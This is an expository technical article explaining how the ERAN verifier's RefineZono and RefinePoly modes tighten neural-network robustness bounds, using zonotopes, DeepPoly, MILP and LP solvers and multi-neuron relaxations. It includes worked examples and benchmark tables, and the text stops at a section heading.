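# RefineZono and RefinePoly: tightening neural network robustness bounds with MILP and LP solvers

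## Two ways to bound a neural network: abstraction and exact solving

RefineZono and RefinePoly are two modes of ERAN, an open-source tool from ETH Zürich for proving that a neural network keeps its answer when its input changes a little. Both modes compute lower and upper bounds on the values each neuron can take. Fast approximate methods often finish within seconds but produce loose bounds, while optimisation solvers produce tight bounds but sometimes take hours or days. *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced RefineZono, which combines the two approaches. RefinePoly does the same with a different fast method.

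Most of the networks in this literature are image classifiers. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant (together, an affine step), then applies an activation function, here ReLU(x) = max(0, x). The last layer has one neuron per label, and the network predicts the label with the highest score.

### Local robustness, soundness and completeness

A classifier can label an image correctly but mislabel a copy that looks identical to a person. Local robustness rules this out around one chosen input. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, give the usual definition. The L∞ ball of radius ε around an input x contains every x′ with max |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ ε, so each pixel may change by up to ε, independently of the others. The network is locally robust at x if it gives every input in that ball the same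 label. To certify an image with label i, a verifier has to show, for every other label j, that score i minus score j stays above zero over the whole ball, so it needs a positive lower bound on that difference.

Testing every possible input is infeasible. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, note that an image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so even two permitted values per pixel give 2⁷⁸⁴ images. A targeted search for inputs that the network misclassifies helps, but it misses some. On one MNIST classifier at ε = 0.3, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, found that a strong gradient-based attack exposed errors on 19.70% of test images, while their solver exposed errors on 24.12%.

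A verifier is sound if it certifies only true properties, and complete if it decides every case given enough time. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) classifies constraint-based methods as complete and abstraction-based methods as approximate. The approximate methods discussed here are still sound. They reason about a set somewhat larger than the set of outputs the network can produce, so a proof over the larger set also holds for the network, but a failed proof leaves the question open. The distinction is less sharp under a time limit, because a complete verifier may also stop before it reaches an answer.

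Approximation can make a verifier's guarantees much weaker. On small MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues compared exact distances to the nearest adversarial example with the distances that several incomplete verifiers could guarantee. Under L∞ perturbation, the best guarantee was in some cases less than half the true distance.

### Why exact answers are expensive

ReLU is two straight lines joined at zero. A neuron is therefore linear over the ball if its input is never negative, in which case the output equals the input, or never positive, in which case the output is 0. The difficulty comes from unstable neurons, whose computed input bounds l and u satisfy l < 0 < u.

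Fixing every ReLU as active or inactive leaves a linear program (LP), as Ehlers (2017) observed in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*. An LP is the problem of optimizing a linear function under linear constraints, and it is relatively easy to solve. But there are up to 2ⁿ ways to fix n ReLUs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which presented an early dedicated solver, reported that naive case splitting runs into this exponential growth in practice, and offered a proof that the verification problem is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in both halves of that proof. They also showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, but can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit.

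Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proved that even after Gaussian noise is added to every weight and constant, no exact verifier has polynomial expected running time for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems efficiently. Under that assumption, the hard cases do not all depend on rare coincidences among the weights that a little noise would remove. The theorem concerns the worst case, where an adversary chooses the starting network, so it leaves open how hard trained networks usually are to verify.

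For trained networks the unstable count matters far more than the size. Tjeng and colleagues timed two MNIST classifiers with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs each, at ε = 0.1. The first had on average 121 unstable neurons per image and took 3.5 seconds; the second, trained differently, had 546 and took 136 seconds. A network ten times as large, with 48,064 ReLUs but only 312 of them unstable, took 46 seconds. (The unstable count is not the whole story. The solver could also rule out more wrong labels in advance on the faster networks.)

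### DeepZ: zonotopes

Abstraction avoids the case split by pushing a whole set of inputs through the network at once, enclosed in a simple shape. An abstract domain is a family of such shapes. DeepZ, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, presented at NeurIPS 2018, uses zonotopes. It writes each neuron as a constant plus coefficients times noise symbols:

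x̂ = c₀ + c₁η₁ + c₂η₂ + …, with each ηᵢ in [−1, 1].

The lower bound is c₀ minus the sum of the |cᵢ|, and the upper bound is c₀ plus that sum. This is better than a plain interval per neuron because neurons share the symbols. If two neurons both equal η₁, their difference is exactly 0, whereas intervals alone would give [−2, 2]. Affine steps lose no precision, because a weighted sum of such expressions has the same form.

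ReLU is where precision leaks. For a neuron with l ≥ 0 DeepZ copies the expression, and for u ≤ 0 it writes 0. For an unstable neuron it uses

ŷ = λx̂ + μ + μη_new, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

Geometrically, this is a slanted band whose upper edge joins the two ends of the ReLU graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), and whose lower edge runs parallel to it through the origin. The value of the new symbol η_new determines where the output lies between the edges. A flatter or steeper band would also be sound, but Singh and colleagues prove that this slope gives the smallest area in the input–output plane. The band's defect is that its lower edge is below zero for negative inputs, so DeepZ allows negative outputs that a ReLU cannot produce.

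Each unstable neuron adds one symbol, and the ReLU step takes time linear in the number of symbols. DeepZ rounds its coefficients outwards so that floating-point error cannot make a proof unsound. On a robustly trained convolutional MNIST network with 88,500 hidden neurons, it certified 97% of images at ε = 0.1, in 133 seconds on average.

### DeepPoly: two lines and back-substitution

DeepPoly, from the same group, gives each neuron one lower and one upper linear constraint in terms of earlier neurons, plus numerical bounds. For an unstable ReLU, the upper constraint is the same chord, y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l). The lower constraint is whichever of y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x leaves the smaller area, which is y ≥ 0 when u ≤ −l and y ≥ x otherwise. Both hold for every ReLU, but DeepPoly keeps only one because a sum of p such neurons would otherwise have 2ᵖ possible lower constraints, and the number would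 grow again at the next layer.

To get a numerical bound, DeepPoly substitutes backwards. It replaces each neuron in an expression by its constraint in terms of the layer before (upper or lower, according to the sign of the coefficient), and repeats until only inputs remain. Take p and q in [−1, 1] and let z = ReLU(p + q) + ReLU(p − q), a piece of the example that Singh and colleagues work through. Each ReLU has input bounds of −2 and 2 and so an output of at most 2, and adding those numbers gives z ≤ 4. Substituting the chords instead gives

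z ≤ 0.5(p + q) + 1 + 0.5(p − q) + 1 = p + 2 ≤ 3,

because q cancels. The true maximum is 2. For one neuron, in a network with L layers of at most n neurons, this costs on the order of n²L operations.

### The exact encoding and the triangle inside it

The other route writes the network down exactly and hands it to a solver. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) is linear programming in which some variables must be integers. Tjeng and colleagues encode an unstable y = ReLU(x) with one extra variable a, which may only be 0 or 1:

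- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ x − l(1 − a)

With a = 0, the first and third constraints force y = 0, and the second then requires x ≤ 0. With a = 1, the second and fourth force y = x, and the first requires x ≥ 0. The constraints therefore encode ReLU exactly. Stable neurons don't need the variable a. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen still build on this encoding in their 2025 verifier.

Now let a take any value between 0 and 1. The third constraint says a ≥ y/u. The fourth, since l is negative, says a ≤ (x − l − y)/(−l). A suitable a exists only if the first quantity is no larger than the second, and multiplying out gives

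y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

The upper bound given by the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u), together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, encloses a triangle whose third corner is (0, 0). Ehlers had already used these three inequalities to approximate a network by a linear program. This triangle relaxation is the tightest convex enclosure of one ReLU, given only the bounds on its input. DeepPoly keeps two of the triangle's three sides, while DeepZ's band contains the triangle and has exactly twice its area.

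*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) recounts earlier work showing that the tightness of the triangle relaxation limited every fast propagation-based verifier at the time. Verifiers can get past this limit by using more information about the inputs to a neuron or, as RefinePoly does, by relaxing several ReLUs together.

All these shapes depend on l and u, and they all shrink when the bounds tighten. Suppose a neuron has bounds [−1.5, 1] and somebody proves that its input never falls below −1:

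| Enclosure of one ReLU | Area | Bounds [−1.5, 1] | Bounds [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | −ul/2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| DeepPoly | min(u, −l)·(u − l)/2 | 1.25 | 1 |
| DeepZ | −ul | 1.5 | 1 |

If the new bound had reached 0, the neuron would have become stable and all three areas would be zero.

Tighter bounds also help the exact encoding, making it faster rather than more accurate. Any valid l and u give the right answer, but the solver searches by solving linear relaxations, which are weaker when the bounds are loose. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced l and u with the symmetric pair −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u, the average time per image on one MNIST network rose from 3.5 seconds to about 4,600. Most of that time went into computing bounds for later layers, since loose bounds in early layers loosen the bounds in later ones. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) note in *Clip-and-Verify*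 that loose bounds inside the network also lead to deeper case splitting and longer runs in branch and bound, the search method used by the winner of the 2025 verification competition.

### A small network that DeepZ cannot certify

Singh and colleagues illustrate RefineZono on a network with two inputs, both in [0, 1], and two outputs, x₁₃ and x₁₄. They aim to prove that x₁₃ is always greater than x₁₄. Without a solver, DeepZ computes the following.

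| Neuron | Definition | DeepZ expression | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | input | 0.5 + 0.5η₁ | [0, 1] |
| x₂ | input | 0.5 + 0.5η₂ | [0, 1] |
| x₃ | x₁ + x₂ | 1 + 0.5η₁ + 0.5η₂ | [0, 2] |
| x₄ | x₁ − x₂ | 0.5η₁ − 0.5η₂ | [−1, 1] |
| x₅ | ReLU(x₃) | same as x₃ | [0, 2] |
| x₆ | ReLU(x₄) | 0.25 + 0.25η₁ − 0.25η₂ + 0.25η₃ | [−0.5, 1] |
| x₇ | x₅ − x₆ + 1 | 1.75 + 0.25η₁ + 0.75η₂ − 0.25η₃ | [0.5, 3] |
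| x₈ | x₅ − x₆ − 1 | −0.25 + 0.25η₁ + 0.75η₂ − 0.25η₃ | [−1.5, 1] |
| x₉ | ReLU(x₇) | same as x₇ | [0.5, 3] |
| x₁₀ | ReLU(x₈) | 0.2 + 0.1η₁ + 0.3η₂ − 0.1η₃ + 0.3η₄ | [−0.6, 1] |
| x₁₁ | 2x₉ + x₁₀ + 1.25 | 4.95 + 0.6η₁ + 1.8η₂ − 0.6η₃ + 0.3η₄ | [1.65, 8.25] |
| x₁₂ | x₉ − x₁₀ + 1 | 2.55 + 0.15η₁ + 0.45η₂ − 0.15η₃ − 0.3η₄ | [1.5, 3.6] |
| x₁₃ | ReLU(x₁₁) | same as x₁₁ | [1.65, 8.25] |
| x₁₄ | ReLU(x₁₂) | same as x₁₂ | [1.5, 3.6] |

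Only two ReLUs are unstable. For x₆, l = −1 and u = 1, so λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25. For x₁₀, l = −1.5 and u = 1, so λ = 0.4 and μ = 0.3.

The output bounds overlap: x₁₃ could be as low as 1.65 and x₁₄ as high as 3.6. Comparing separate bounds is crude, though, since the two outputs share symbols. Subtracting the expressions first gives

x₁₃ − x₁₄ = 2.4 + 0.45η₁ + 1.35η₂ − 0.45η₃ + 0.6η₄,

whose minimum is 2.4 − 2.85 = −0.45. That is much closer, but still negative, so DeepZ fails.

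The network is in fact robust. Both outputs are positive, so their difference equals x₉ + 2x₁₀ + 0.25. For real inputs, x₇ is at least 1, and x₁₀ is at least 0 because it is a ReLU output. The difference is therefore at least 1.25, and it equals 1.25 when both inputs are 0. DeepZ's worst case occurs at the same input, where η₁ = η₂ = −1, but its other two symbols can take values that make x₆ = 0.5 and x₁₀ = −0.6, while both are 0 in the real network. These two small errors, one per unstable neuron, lower the margin from 1.25 to −0.45.

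DeepPoly does better on this network. Its lower constraint for x₁₀ is x₁₀ ≥ 0, and back-substitution gives x₇ ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 0.5 ≥ 0.5, so the difference x₁₃ − x₁₄ is at least 0.5 + 0 + 0.25 = 0.75 and the proof succeeds. DeepPoly has to bound the difference directly because its separate bounds, x₁₃ ≥ 2.25 and x₁₄ ≤ 4, overlap. The example is therefore a good illustration of how bound refinement can repair a zonotope analysis, but the property can also be proved without a solver.

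## RefineZono: tightening zonotope bounds with MILP and LP

RefineZono runs the same zonotope analysis as DeepZ, but between layers it uses a solver to recompute some neurons' bounds from the network's equations. The zonotope analysis then uses these tighter bounds to shrink the next ReLU approximations. The two-input network that DeepZ could not certify illustrates each step.

### The example network, refined

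After the first affine layer, DeepZ's bounds of [0, 2] for x₃ and [−1, 1] for x₄ are already exact, because both are weighted sums of inputs that vary independently. The same holds for any network whose inputs fill a box, so RefineZono skips refinement there.

After the second affine step DeepZ has x₇ in [0.5, 3] and x₈ in [−1.5, 1]. Here Singh and colleagues call a MILP solver. Only one ReLU so far is unstable, x₆ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), so the exact encoding has one binary variable and two cases:

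- If the ReLU is inactive, x₆ = 0 and x₇ = x₁ + x₂ + 1.
- If the ReLU is active, x₆ = x₁ − x₂ and x₇ = 2x₂ + 1.

Either way x₇ is at least 1, and because x₈ = x₇ − 2, x₈ is at least −1. The upper bounds do not change.

RefineZono keeps these intervals beside the zonotope expressions, and a neuron's value has to satisfy both. x₇ is positive, so x₉ copies it. For x₈ the new lower bound shrinks the ReLU band: λ rises from 0.4 to 0.5 and μ falls from 0.3 to 0.25. The result is

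x̂₁₀ = 0.125 + 0.125η₁ + 0.375η₂ − 0.125η₃ + 0.25η₄.

Oddly, the expressions taken alone are now worse for the final comparison. Subtracting them gives

x₁₃ − x₁₄ = 2.25 + 0.5η₁ + 1.5η₂ − 0.5η₃ + 0.5η₄,

whose minimum is −0.75, where plain DeepZ had −0.45. The steeper band reaches lower at x₈ = −1.5, a value that the expression for x₈ still allows. The interval rules that value out, so the gain from refinement only appears when the analysis uses the intervals as well. They give x₉ ≥ 1 and x₁₀ ≥ −0.5, and since the difference equals x₉ + 2x₁₀ + 0.25, it is at least 0.25.

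Singh and colleagues finish the proof differently, by solving an LP for each bound on x₁₁ and x₁₂. Each LP encodes the whole network up to that neuron, with the triangle relaxation in place of each unstable ReLU. For x₁₁ = 2x₉ + x₁₀ + 1.25, we have x₉ ≥ 1 from the MILP step and x₁₀ ≥ 0 from the triangle, so x₁₁ ≥ 3.25. For x₁₂ = x₉ − x₁₀ + 1, the triangle's other lower side gives x₁₀ ≥ x₈ = x₉ − 2, so x₁₂ ≤ 3.

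| Neuron | DeepZ alone | RefineZono | Source of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₇ | [0.5, 3] | [1, 3] | MILP |
| x₈ | [−1.5, 1] | [−1, 1] | MILP |
| x₁₀ | [−0.6, 1] | [−0.5, 1] | smaller ReLU band |
| x₁₁, x₁₃ | [1.65, 8.25] | [3.25, 8.25] | LP |
| x₁₂, x₁₄ | [1.5, 3.6] | [2, 3] | LP |

Both outputs are positive, so their ReLUs leave them unchanged. Robustness follows because x₁₃ is at least 3.25 and x₁₄ is at most 3. Both LP bounds are exact, because x₁₃ equals 3.25 when both inputs are 0 and x₁₄ equals 3 when both are 1. The bounds also depend on the MILP step, because with DeepZ's original bounds the same LP would give only x₁₁ ≥ 2.25, and the output intervals would still overlap.

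### The algorithm, layer by layer

On a larger network the user divides the layers into three consecutive groups: MILP refinement for the earliest, LP refinement for the next, and abstraction alone for the rest. In a layer with refinement, RefineZono does the following:

1. It applies DeepZ's affine step and reads off bounds for every neuron.
2. It encodes the network up to this layer, exactly for MILP or with triangles for LP, using the best bounds found so far.
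3. For each neuron selected, the solver minimises and then maximises the neuron's value. Refining all p neurons of a layer therefore means solving 2p optimisation problems.
4. It intersects the zonotope with the new intervals and applies the ReLU step with the new bounds.

The groups come in this order because an exact encoding has to include the unstable ReLUs of all earlier layers, so each MILP gets harder to solve as the analysis goes deeper. An LP has no integer variables, so it scales to deeper layers but gives looser bounds. The last group uses no solver, but it starts from tighter bounds than DeepZ would have had.

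RefineZono's bounds must never be tighter than the true range of a neuron's values. A MILP solved to completion gives exact bounds. An LP relaxation encloses the real network, so its minimum can't be higher than the true minimum. While a MILP solver minimises a neuron's value, it keeps both the best solution found so far and a proven lower bound on all solutions. If time runs out, RefineZono uses that lower bound, which may be loose but is still valid. When maximising, it uses the proven upper bound in the same way.

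A faster computer can therefore certify more images with the same settings. ETH Zurich's SRI Lab, which develops ERAN, warns users of this in the tool's documentation, which lists a default timeout of one second for both LP and MILP.

Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025) have since checked the soundness argument mechanically in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*. Their tool, ProveSound, takes a verifier's rule for one network operation and tries to prove that the rule's output always encloses the true values. It proved RefineZono's ReLU rule sound in about one second. The affine rule took 330 seconds for layers of up to 2,048 neurons, in networks with any number of layers. The proofs cover the mathematical rules, but not ERAN's code or rounding errors inside the LP and MILP solver. The SRI Lab also excludes those rounding errors from ERAN's floating-point guarantee.

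### Choosing which neurons to refine

Refining every neuron with MILP would be too slow on most networks, so RefineZono ranks them. It first drops any neuron that DeepZ has proved non-positive, since its output is already known. It then makes two rankings of the others:

- by width, u − l, with the widest interval first;
- by the sum of the absolute weights on the neuron's outgoing connections, with the largest sum first.

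RefineZono adds each neuron's two ranks and puts the smallest totals first. In the example network, x₇ and x₈ both have width 2.5. The outgoing weights of x₇ are 2 and 1, and those of x₈ are 1 and −1. Their absolute values sum to 3 for x₇ and 2 for x₈, so x₇ comes first. The ReLU of x₇ is already stable, but a loose bound on a stable neuron still loosens the bounds in later layers.

The top-ranked fraction θ of the layer's neurons gets the full timeout T. A further fraction δ gets a shorter timeout, equal to β times the average solving time in the first group. For the fully connected MNIST networks, Singh and colleagues set T to one second and β to 0.5, and used MILP in layers 2 to 4 and LP in later layers. The full timeout went to every candidate in layer 2, 20% of them in layer 3, and 4% in layer 4. The remaining candidates got the shorter timeout.

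To test the ranking, Singh and colleagues reversed it on an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, so that the neurons ranked least important got the most solver time. The average running time hardly changed, and the analysis failed to certify two images that it had certified with the normal order. This is weak support for the heuristic, from one network and fewer than 100 images. But the test was also mild, since the reversal only changed which candidates got the longer timeout, and all of them still got some refinement.

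Zhou and colleagues later compared several rules for choosing which neurons' bounds to tighten in their own method. Ranking by bound width did worse than BaBSR, a score that branch-and-bound verifiers use to choose the next ReLU to split. The result doesn't transfer directly to RefineZono, because their method and networks are different and they tested width without the outgoing weights. Still, a wide interval may matter little to the property being verified, and neither width nor the weights of a single layer measure a neuron's effect on the final margin.

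### Complete mode

RefineZono can also run as a complete verifier. In this mode, it runs DeepZ once through the whole network and stops if that proves robustness. Otherwise, it uses the bounds from that run to encode the entire network as a MILP, and adds the constraint that some wrong label j scores at least as high as the correct label i. If no input in the ball satisfies all the constraints, j scores below i for every input in the ball. Any input that does satisfy them is a counterexample.

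So the solver works on the final question directly, without first computing bounds for the earlier layers. The SRI Lab's recommended settings for complete verification do the same, using plain DeepZ or DeepPoly to compute the bounds.

Singh and colleagues tested complete mode on two small networks. One came from ACAS Xu, a family of networks for aircraft collision avoidance, and had five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. They tried to prove property 9 from a set by Katz and colleagues, which was known to be hard. They split the input region into 6,300 equal parts and verified each separately, which took 227 seconds, or less than 0.04 seconds per part. That was over four times faster than the best earlier verifier, which Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, identify as Neurify. ERAN's documentation now lists an average of 9 seconds for the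 same property. Much of this performance must be due to the splitting, which is practical with five inputs but infeasible with the 784 of an MNIST image.

The other test is more informative about the value of zonotopes. Singh and colleagues took an MNIST network with three layers of 50 neurons and, at ε = 0.03, solved the same robustness questions with MILPs built from three kinds of initial bounds. They chose this ε because DeepZ alone certified fewer than 40% of the images, so most images needed the solver.

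| Initial bounds for the MILP | Images certified | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes (RefineZono) | 85% | 28 s |
| LP | 85% | 35 s |
| Intervals | 85% | 123 s |

All three certified the same share, as complete verifiers should, so only the time differs. Interval bounds are quick to compute but leave the MILP with loose constraints, while LP bounds are tighter but each require a solver call. Zonotopes fall between the two. They save a lot of time compared with intervals, but only a fifth of the running time compared with LP, on one small network. The interval and LP versions stand in for the method of Tjeng and colleagues, which also uses those two techniques to compute bounds. Singh and colleagues wrote both versions themselves, so the comparison tests the initial bounds well but the rival tool less directly.

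### Tests on networks too large for exact answers

For ten other networks, Singh and colleagues chose values of ε at which complete verification was no longer feasible, and used layer-by-layer refinement. They took the first 100 test images of MNIST or CIFAR10 (small colour photographs), removed those the network misclassified, and recorded the share certified and the mean time per image. In the table, 6×100 means six layers of 100 neurons, and "Conv" marks a convolutional network. An asterisk marks networks trained for robustness with DiffAI, which uses abstract domains during training.

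| Network | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly | RefineZono |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100* | 0.07 | 38%, 0.6 s | 53%, 0.3 s | 53%, 381 s |
| MNIST 6×100 | 0.02 | 31%, 0.6 s | 47%, 0.2 s | 67%, 194 s |
| MNIST 9×100 | 0.02 | 28%, 1.0 s | 44%, 0.3 s | 59%, 246 s |
| MNIST 6×200 | 0.015 | 13%, 1.8 s | 32%, 0.5 s | 39%, 567 s |
| MNIST 9×200 | 0.015 | 12%, 3.7 s | 30%, 0.9 s | 38%, 826 s |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 0.12 | 7%, 1.4 s | 13%, 6.0 s | 21%, 748 s |
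| MNIST ConvBig* | 0.2 | 79%, 7 s | 78%, 61 s | 80%, 193 s |
| MNIST ConvSuper* | 0.1 | 97%, 133 s | 97%, 400 s | 97%, 665 s |
| CIFAR10 6×100 | 0.0012 | 31%, 4.0 s | 46%, 0.6 s | 46%, 765 s |
| CIFAR10 ConvSmall* | 0.03 | 17%, 5.8 s | 21%, 20 s | 21%, 550 s |

RefineZono certified more images than DeepPoly on six networks and the same share on the other four. The gain was largest on MNIST 6×100, where the share rose from 47% to 67%. On ConvBig the gain was only a couple of images, which is very weak evidence of an improvement. The tie on ConvSuper is also uninformative, because DeepZ had certified 97% there and was too slow for Singh and colleagues to try a larger ε.

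On the fully connected networks, RefineZono took roughly 800 to 1,300 times as long as DeepPoly. At 826 seconds per image, verifying 100 images on the 9×200 network would take about 23 hours, compared with a minute and a half for DeepPoly. RefineZono was still much faster than the exact alternative. Computing bounds for that network with an LP per neuron took more than 20 minutes before any MILP started, and the full method of Tjeng and colleagues did not finish within several days on images that RefineZono verified in 14 minutes.

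Network size alone doesn't predict these running times. ConvBig has almost ten times as many neurons as the MNIST ConvSmall and a larger ε, yet RefineZono ran almost four times faster on it, with the same solver settings and on the same kind of machine. Singh and colleagues attribute this to robust training. Such training leaves fewer neurons that can take positive values, so RefineZono has fewer candidates to refine, and the solver finishes each one sooner. The three slowest runs in the table were all on networks without robust training. This is at best a tendency, since the robustly trained 5×100 network took twice as long as the ordinary 6×100, though at a much larger ε.

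Singh and colleagues also tuned the settings for each network, trying different values and keeping those that best balanced time and precision. For CIFAR10 6×100, they raised the timeout to six seconds because more inputs make each problem harder. In the convolutional networks, they did not refine the convolutional layers, which have too many candidates, but they refined every candidate in the fully connected layers with timeouts of 10 or 15 seconds. The table therefore shows the performance of a tuned verifier, and anyone with a new network would have to repeat the tuning or accept a worse balance of time and precision.

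RefineZono only tied with DeepPoly in some of the experiments. On CIFAR10 6×100, it took 765 seconds per image to raise DeepZ's 31% to 46%, which DeepPoly reached in 0.6 seconds. Some of the solver's time evidently went into making up for a weak starting point. Singh and colleagues pointed out that their refinement is not limited to zonotopes, and that tighter bounds would help DeepPoly's ReLU constraints in the same way. They expected combining the two to improve the results further.

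## RefinePoly: refining DeepPoly and relaxing several ReLUs together

Later in 2019, Singh, Ganvir and colleagues published the NeurIPS paper *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, which introduced kPoly, the DeepPoly version anticipated in the RefineZono paper. Besides refining bounds, kPoly relaxes several ReLUs of a layer together, a technique they named k-ReLU. ERAN offers the combination as a mode called RefinePoly. The SRI Lab links this mode to the NeurIPS paper and cites the RefineZono paper for the bound refinement. The lab has since added PRIMA, which computes joint relaxations faster.

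Papers use the names RefinePoly and kPoly inconsistently. A 2021 paper from the same group plots them as separate verifiers, so a result for "RefinePoly" may not include joint relaxation.

### Refined bounds in DeepPoly

kPoly can tighten neuron bounds layer by layer, as RefineZono does, but it starts from the bounds that DeepPoly gets by back-substitution. It refines every neuron that can take positive values, using the exact MILP encoding in the second ReLU layer and an LP elsewhere. DeepPoly then recomputes its chord and lower line for each unstable ReLU from the new bounds.

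Even with one triangle per ReLU, the LP can improve on back-substitution, because it keeps all three sides of each triangle while DeepPoly keeps two.

Tighter bounds shrink the area of DeepPoly's enclosure, but they can also change its lower line. Suppose a neuron's input has bounds l = −1.5 and u = 1.2, and the solver raises l to −1. Since u is now larger than −l, DeepPoly switches its lower line from y ≥ 0 to y ≥ x. At x = −1, the new line allows an output of −1, which the old line ruled out. As with RefineZono's zonotopes, a smaller area doesn't guarantee a better final margin.

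If DeepPoly still can't prove the property at the end, kPoly gives the LP solver a linear encoding of the whole network, including the joint constraints, and checks the property again. In their tests, Singh and colleagues used this final LP on all the networks, but refined the neuron bounds only on the fully connected MNIST networks.

### Where one triangle per ReLU stops helping

Even perfect bounds do not make a triangle exact. Singh and colleagues show this on a small network, numbered separately from the RefineZono example. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie in [−1, 1], and the part that matters is:

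- x₃ = x₁ + x₂ and x₄ = x₁ − x₂
- x₅ = ReLU(x₃) and x₆ = ReLU(x₄)
- x₇ = x₅ + 2x₆

The output is ReLU(x₇), and the aim is to prove that it never exceeds 4.

Both x₃ and x₄ range over exactly [−2, 2], so there is nothing left for bound refinement to tighten. The chords are x₅ ≤ 0.5x₃ + 1 and x₆ ≤ 0.5x₄ + 1, and substituting them gives

x₇ ≤ 3 + 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ ≤ 5.

An LP with full triangles also returns 5. Its worst case is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, where x₃ = 0 and x₄ = 2. The real network has x₅ = 0 there, but the triangle allows x₅ = 1, because the point (0, 1) lies on the chord halfway between (−2, 0) and (2, 2). Those two end points only occur when x₄ = 0, but the triangle doesn't depend on x₄, so it also allows x₅ = 1 when x₄ = 2.

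The problem also occurs beyond toy networks. In *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification*, Roth (2021) describes very computationally intensive experiments in which Salman and colleagues solved LPs to get the best triangle-based bounds for every neuron. This did little to close the gap to an exact MILP verifier. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2026) call this limit the single-neuron convex barrier in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*. MILP refinement gets past it, but only in the early layers, where exact encodings are computationally feasible.

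### Relaxing k ReLUs together

k-ReLU adds constraints that link the inputs of different ReLUs. In the example, x₃ + x₄ = 2x₁ and x₃ − x₄ = 2x₂, so DeepPoly can show that x₃ + x₄, x₃ − x₄, x₄ − x₃ and −x₃ − x₄ are all at most 2. Now consider the expression 2x₅ + 2x₆ − x₃ − x₄. The two ReLUs can be active or inactive in four combinations, and in each one the expression reduces to one of those four sums:

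| x₅ | x₆ | 2x₅ + 2x₆ − x₃ − x₄ equals |
|---|---|---|
| active | active | x₃ + x₄ |
| active | inactive | x₃ − x₄ |
| inactive | active | x₄ − x₃ |
| inactive | inactive | −x₃ − x₄ |

So the joint constraint 2x₅ + 2x₆ − x₃ − x₄ ≤ 2 always holds. Adding the two chords gives a weaker bound, with 4 on the right-hand side.

Since x₃ + x₄ = 2x₁, the joint constraint gives x₅ + x₆ ≤ 1 + x₁ ≤ 2. Since x₆ ≤ 2 as well, x₇ = (x₅ + x₆) + x₆ is at most 4. This proves the property, and the bound is exact because x₇ equals 4 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1.

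For a general group of k ReLUs, kPoly does the following:

1. It uses DeepPoly to bound every sum of the k inputs with coefficients −1, 0 or 1. That makes 3ᵏ − 1 inequalities, or 8 for a pair and 26 for a triple.
2. It splits the resulting region into 2ᵏ cases, one for each combination of active and inactive ReLUs. Within a case every ReLU is linear.
3. It computes the convex hull of all the cases, the smallest convex set that contains them, and gives the hull's inequalities to the LP solver.

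For the given groups and input inequalities, no convex relaxation can be tighter than this hull. The hull is still an approximation because it includes unreachable points that are averages of reachable ones, and it loses relations between neurons in different groups.

Singh and colleagues measured the volume of the box that encloses all possible outputs of the 9×200 MNIST network at ε = 0.015. Relaxing ReLUs in pairs made the volume about seven orders of magnitude smaller than using single triangles did, and relaxing them in triples made it about nine orders smaller. Because the box has ten dimensions, one per label, these reductions correspond to score ranges that are on average about five and eight times narrower.

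The slowest step is computing the convex hull, which takes exponential time in k in the worst case. kPoly therefore computes exact hulls only for pairs and triples. To handle a block of five ReLUs, it relaxes each of the ten possible triples and combines the constraints.

kPoly groups ReLUs with large triangle areas together, since they have the most precision to gain. This choice hardly mattered in the one test of it. On the first 100 images for the MNIST ConvSmall network, kPoly certified 35 with this grouping and 34 with random groups. With single triangles it certified only 20, though it took just 9 seconds per image. kPoly did not refine neuron bounds on this network, so the gain from 20 to 35 can be credited to the joint constraints.

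### PRIMA: approximate hulls and many more groups

*PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk et al., 2021) replaced the exact hulls with approximate ones. For a group of four ReLUs, the standard hull computation takes several minutes, while PRIMA's takes less than 50 milliseconds. The approximate hull always contains the exact one, so the verifier stays sound. On about 400 groups of three ReLUs from one MNIST image, the approximate method was on average 200 times faster, and its hulls were only a few percent larger. It also produced about a quarter as many constraints, which made the LPs quicker to solve.

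Müller and colleagues found it better to spend the saved time on many more overlapping groups of three neurons than on larger groups. In the 2022 version of the paper, they explain that kPoly had time for only a few, mostly disjoint groups, and so missed many dependencies within a layer. Many small overlapping groups capture most of these dependencies. PRIMA also handles other activation functions, such as sigmoid and tanh, for which exact hulls are impractical even with three neurons.

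### Results on 1,000 images

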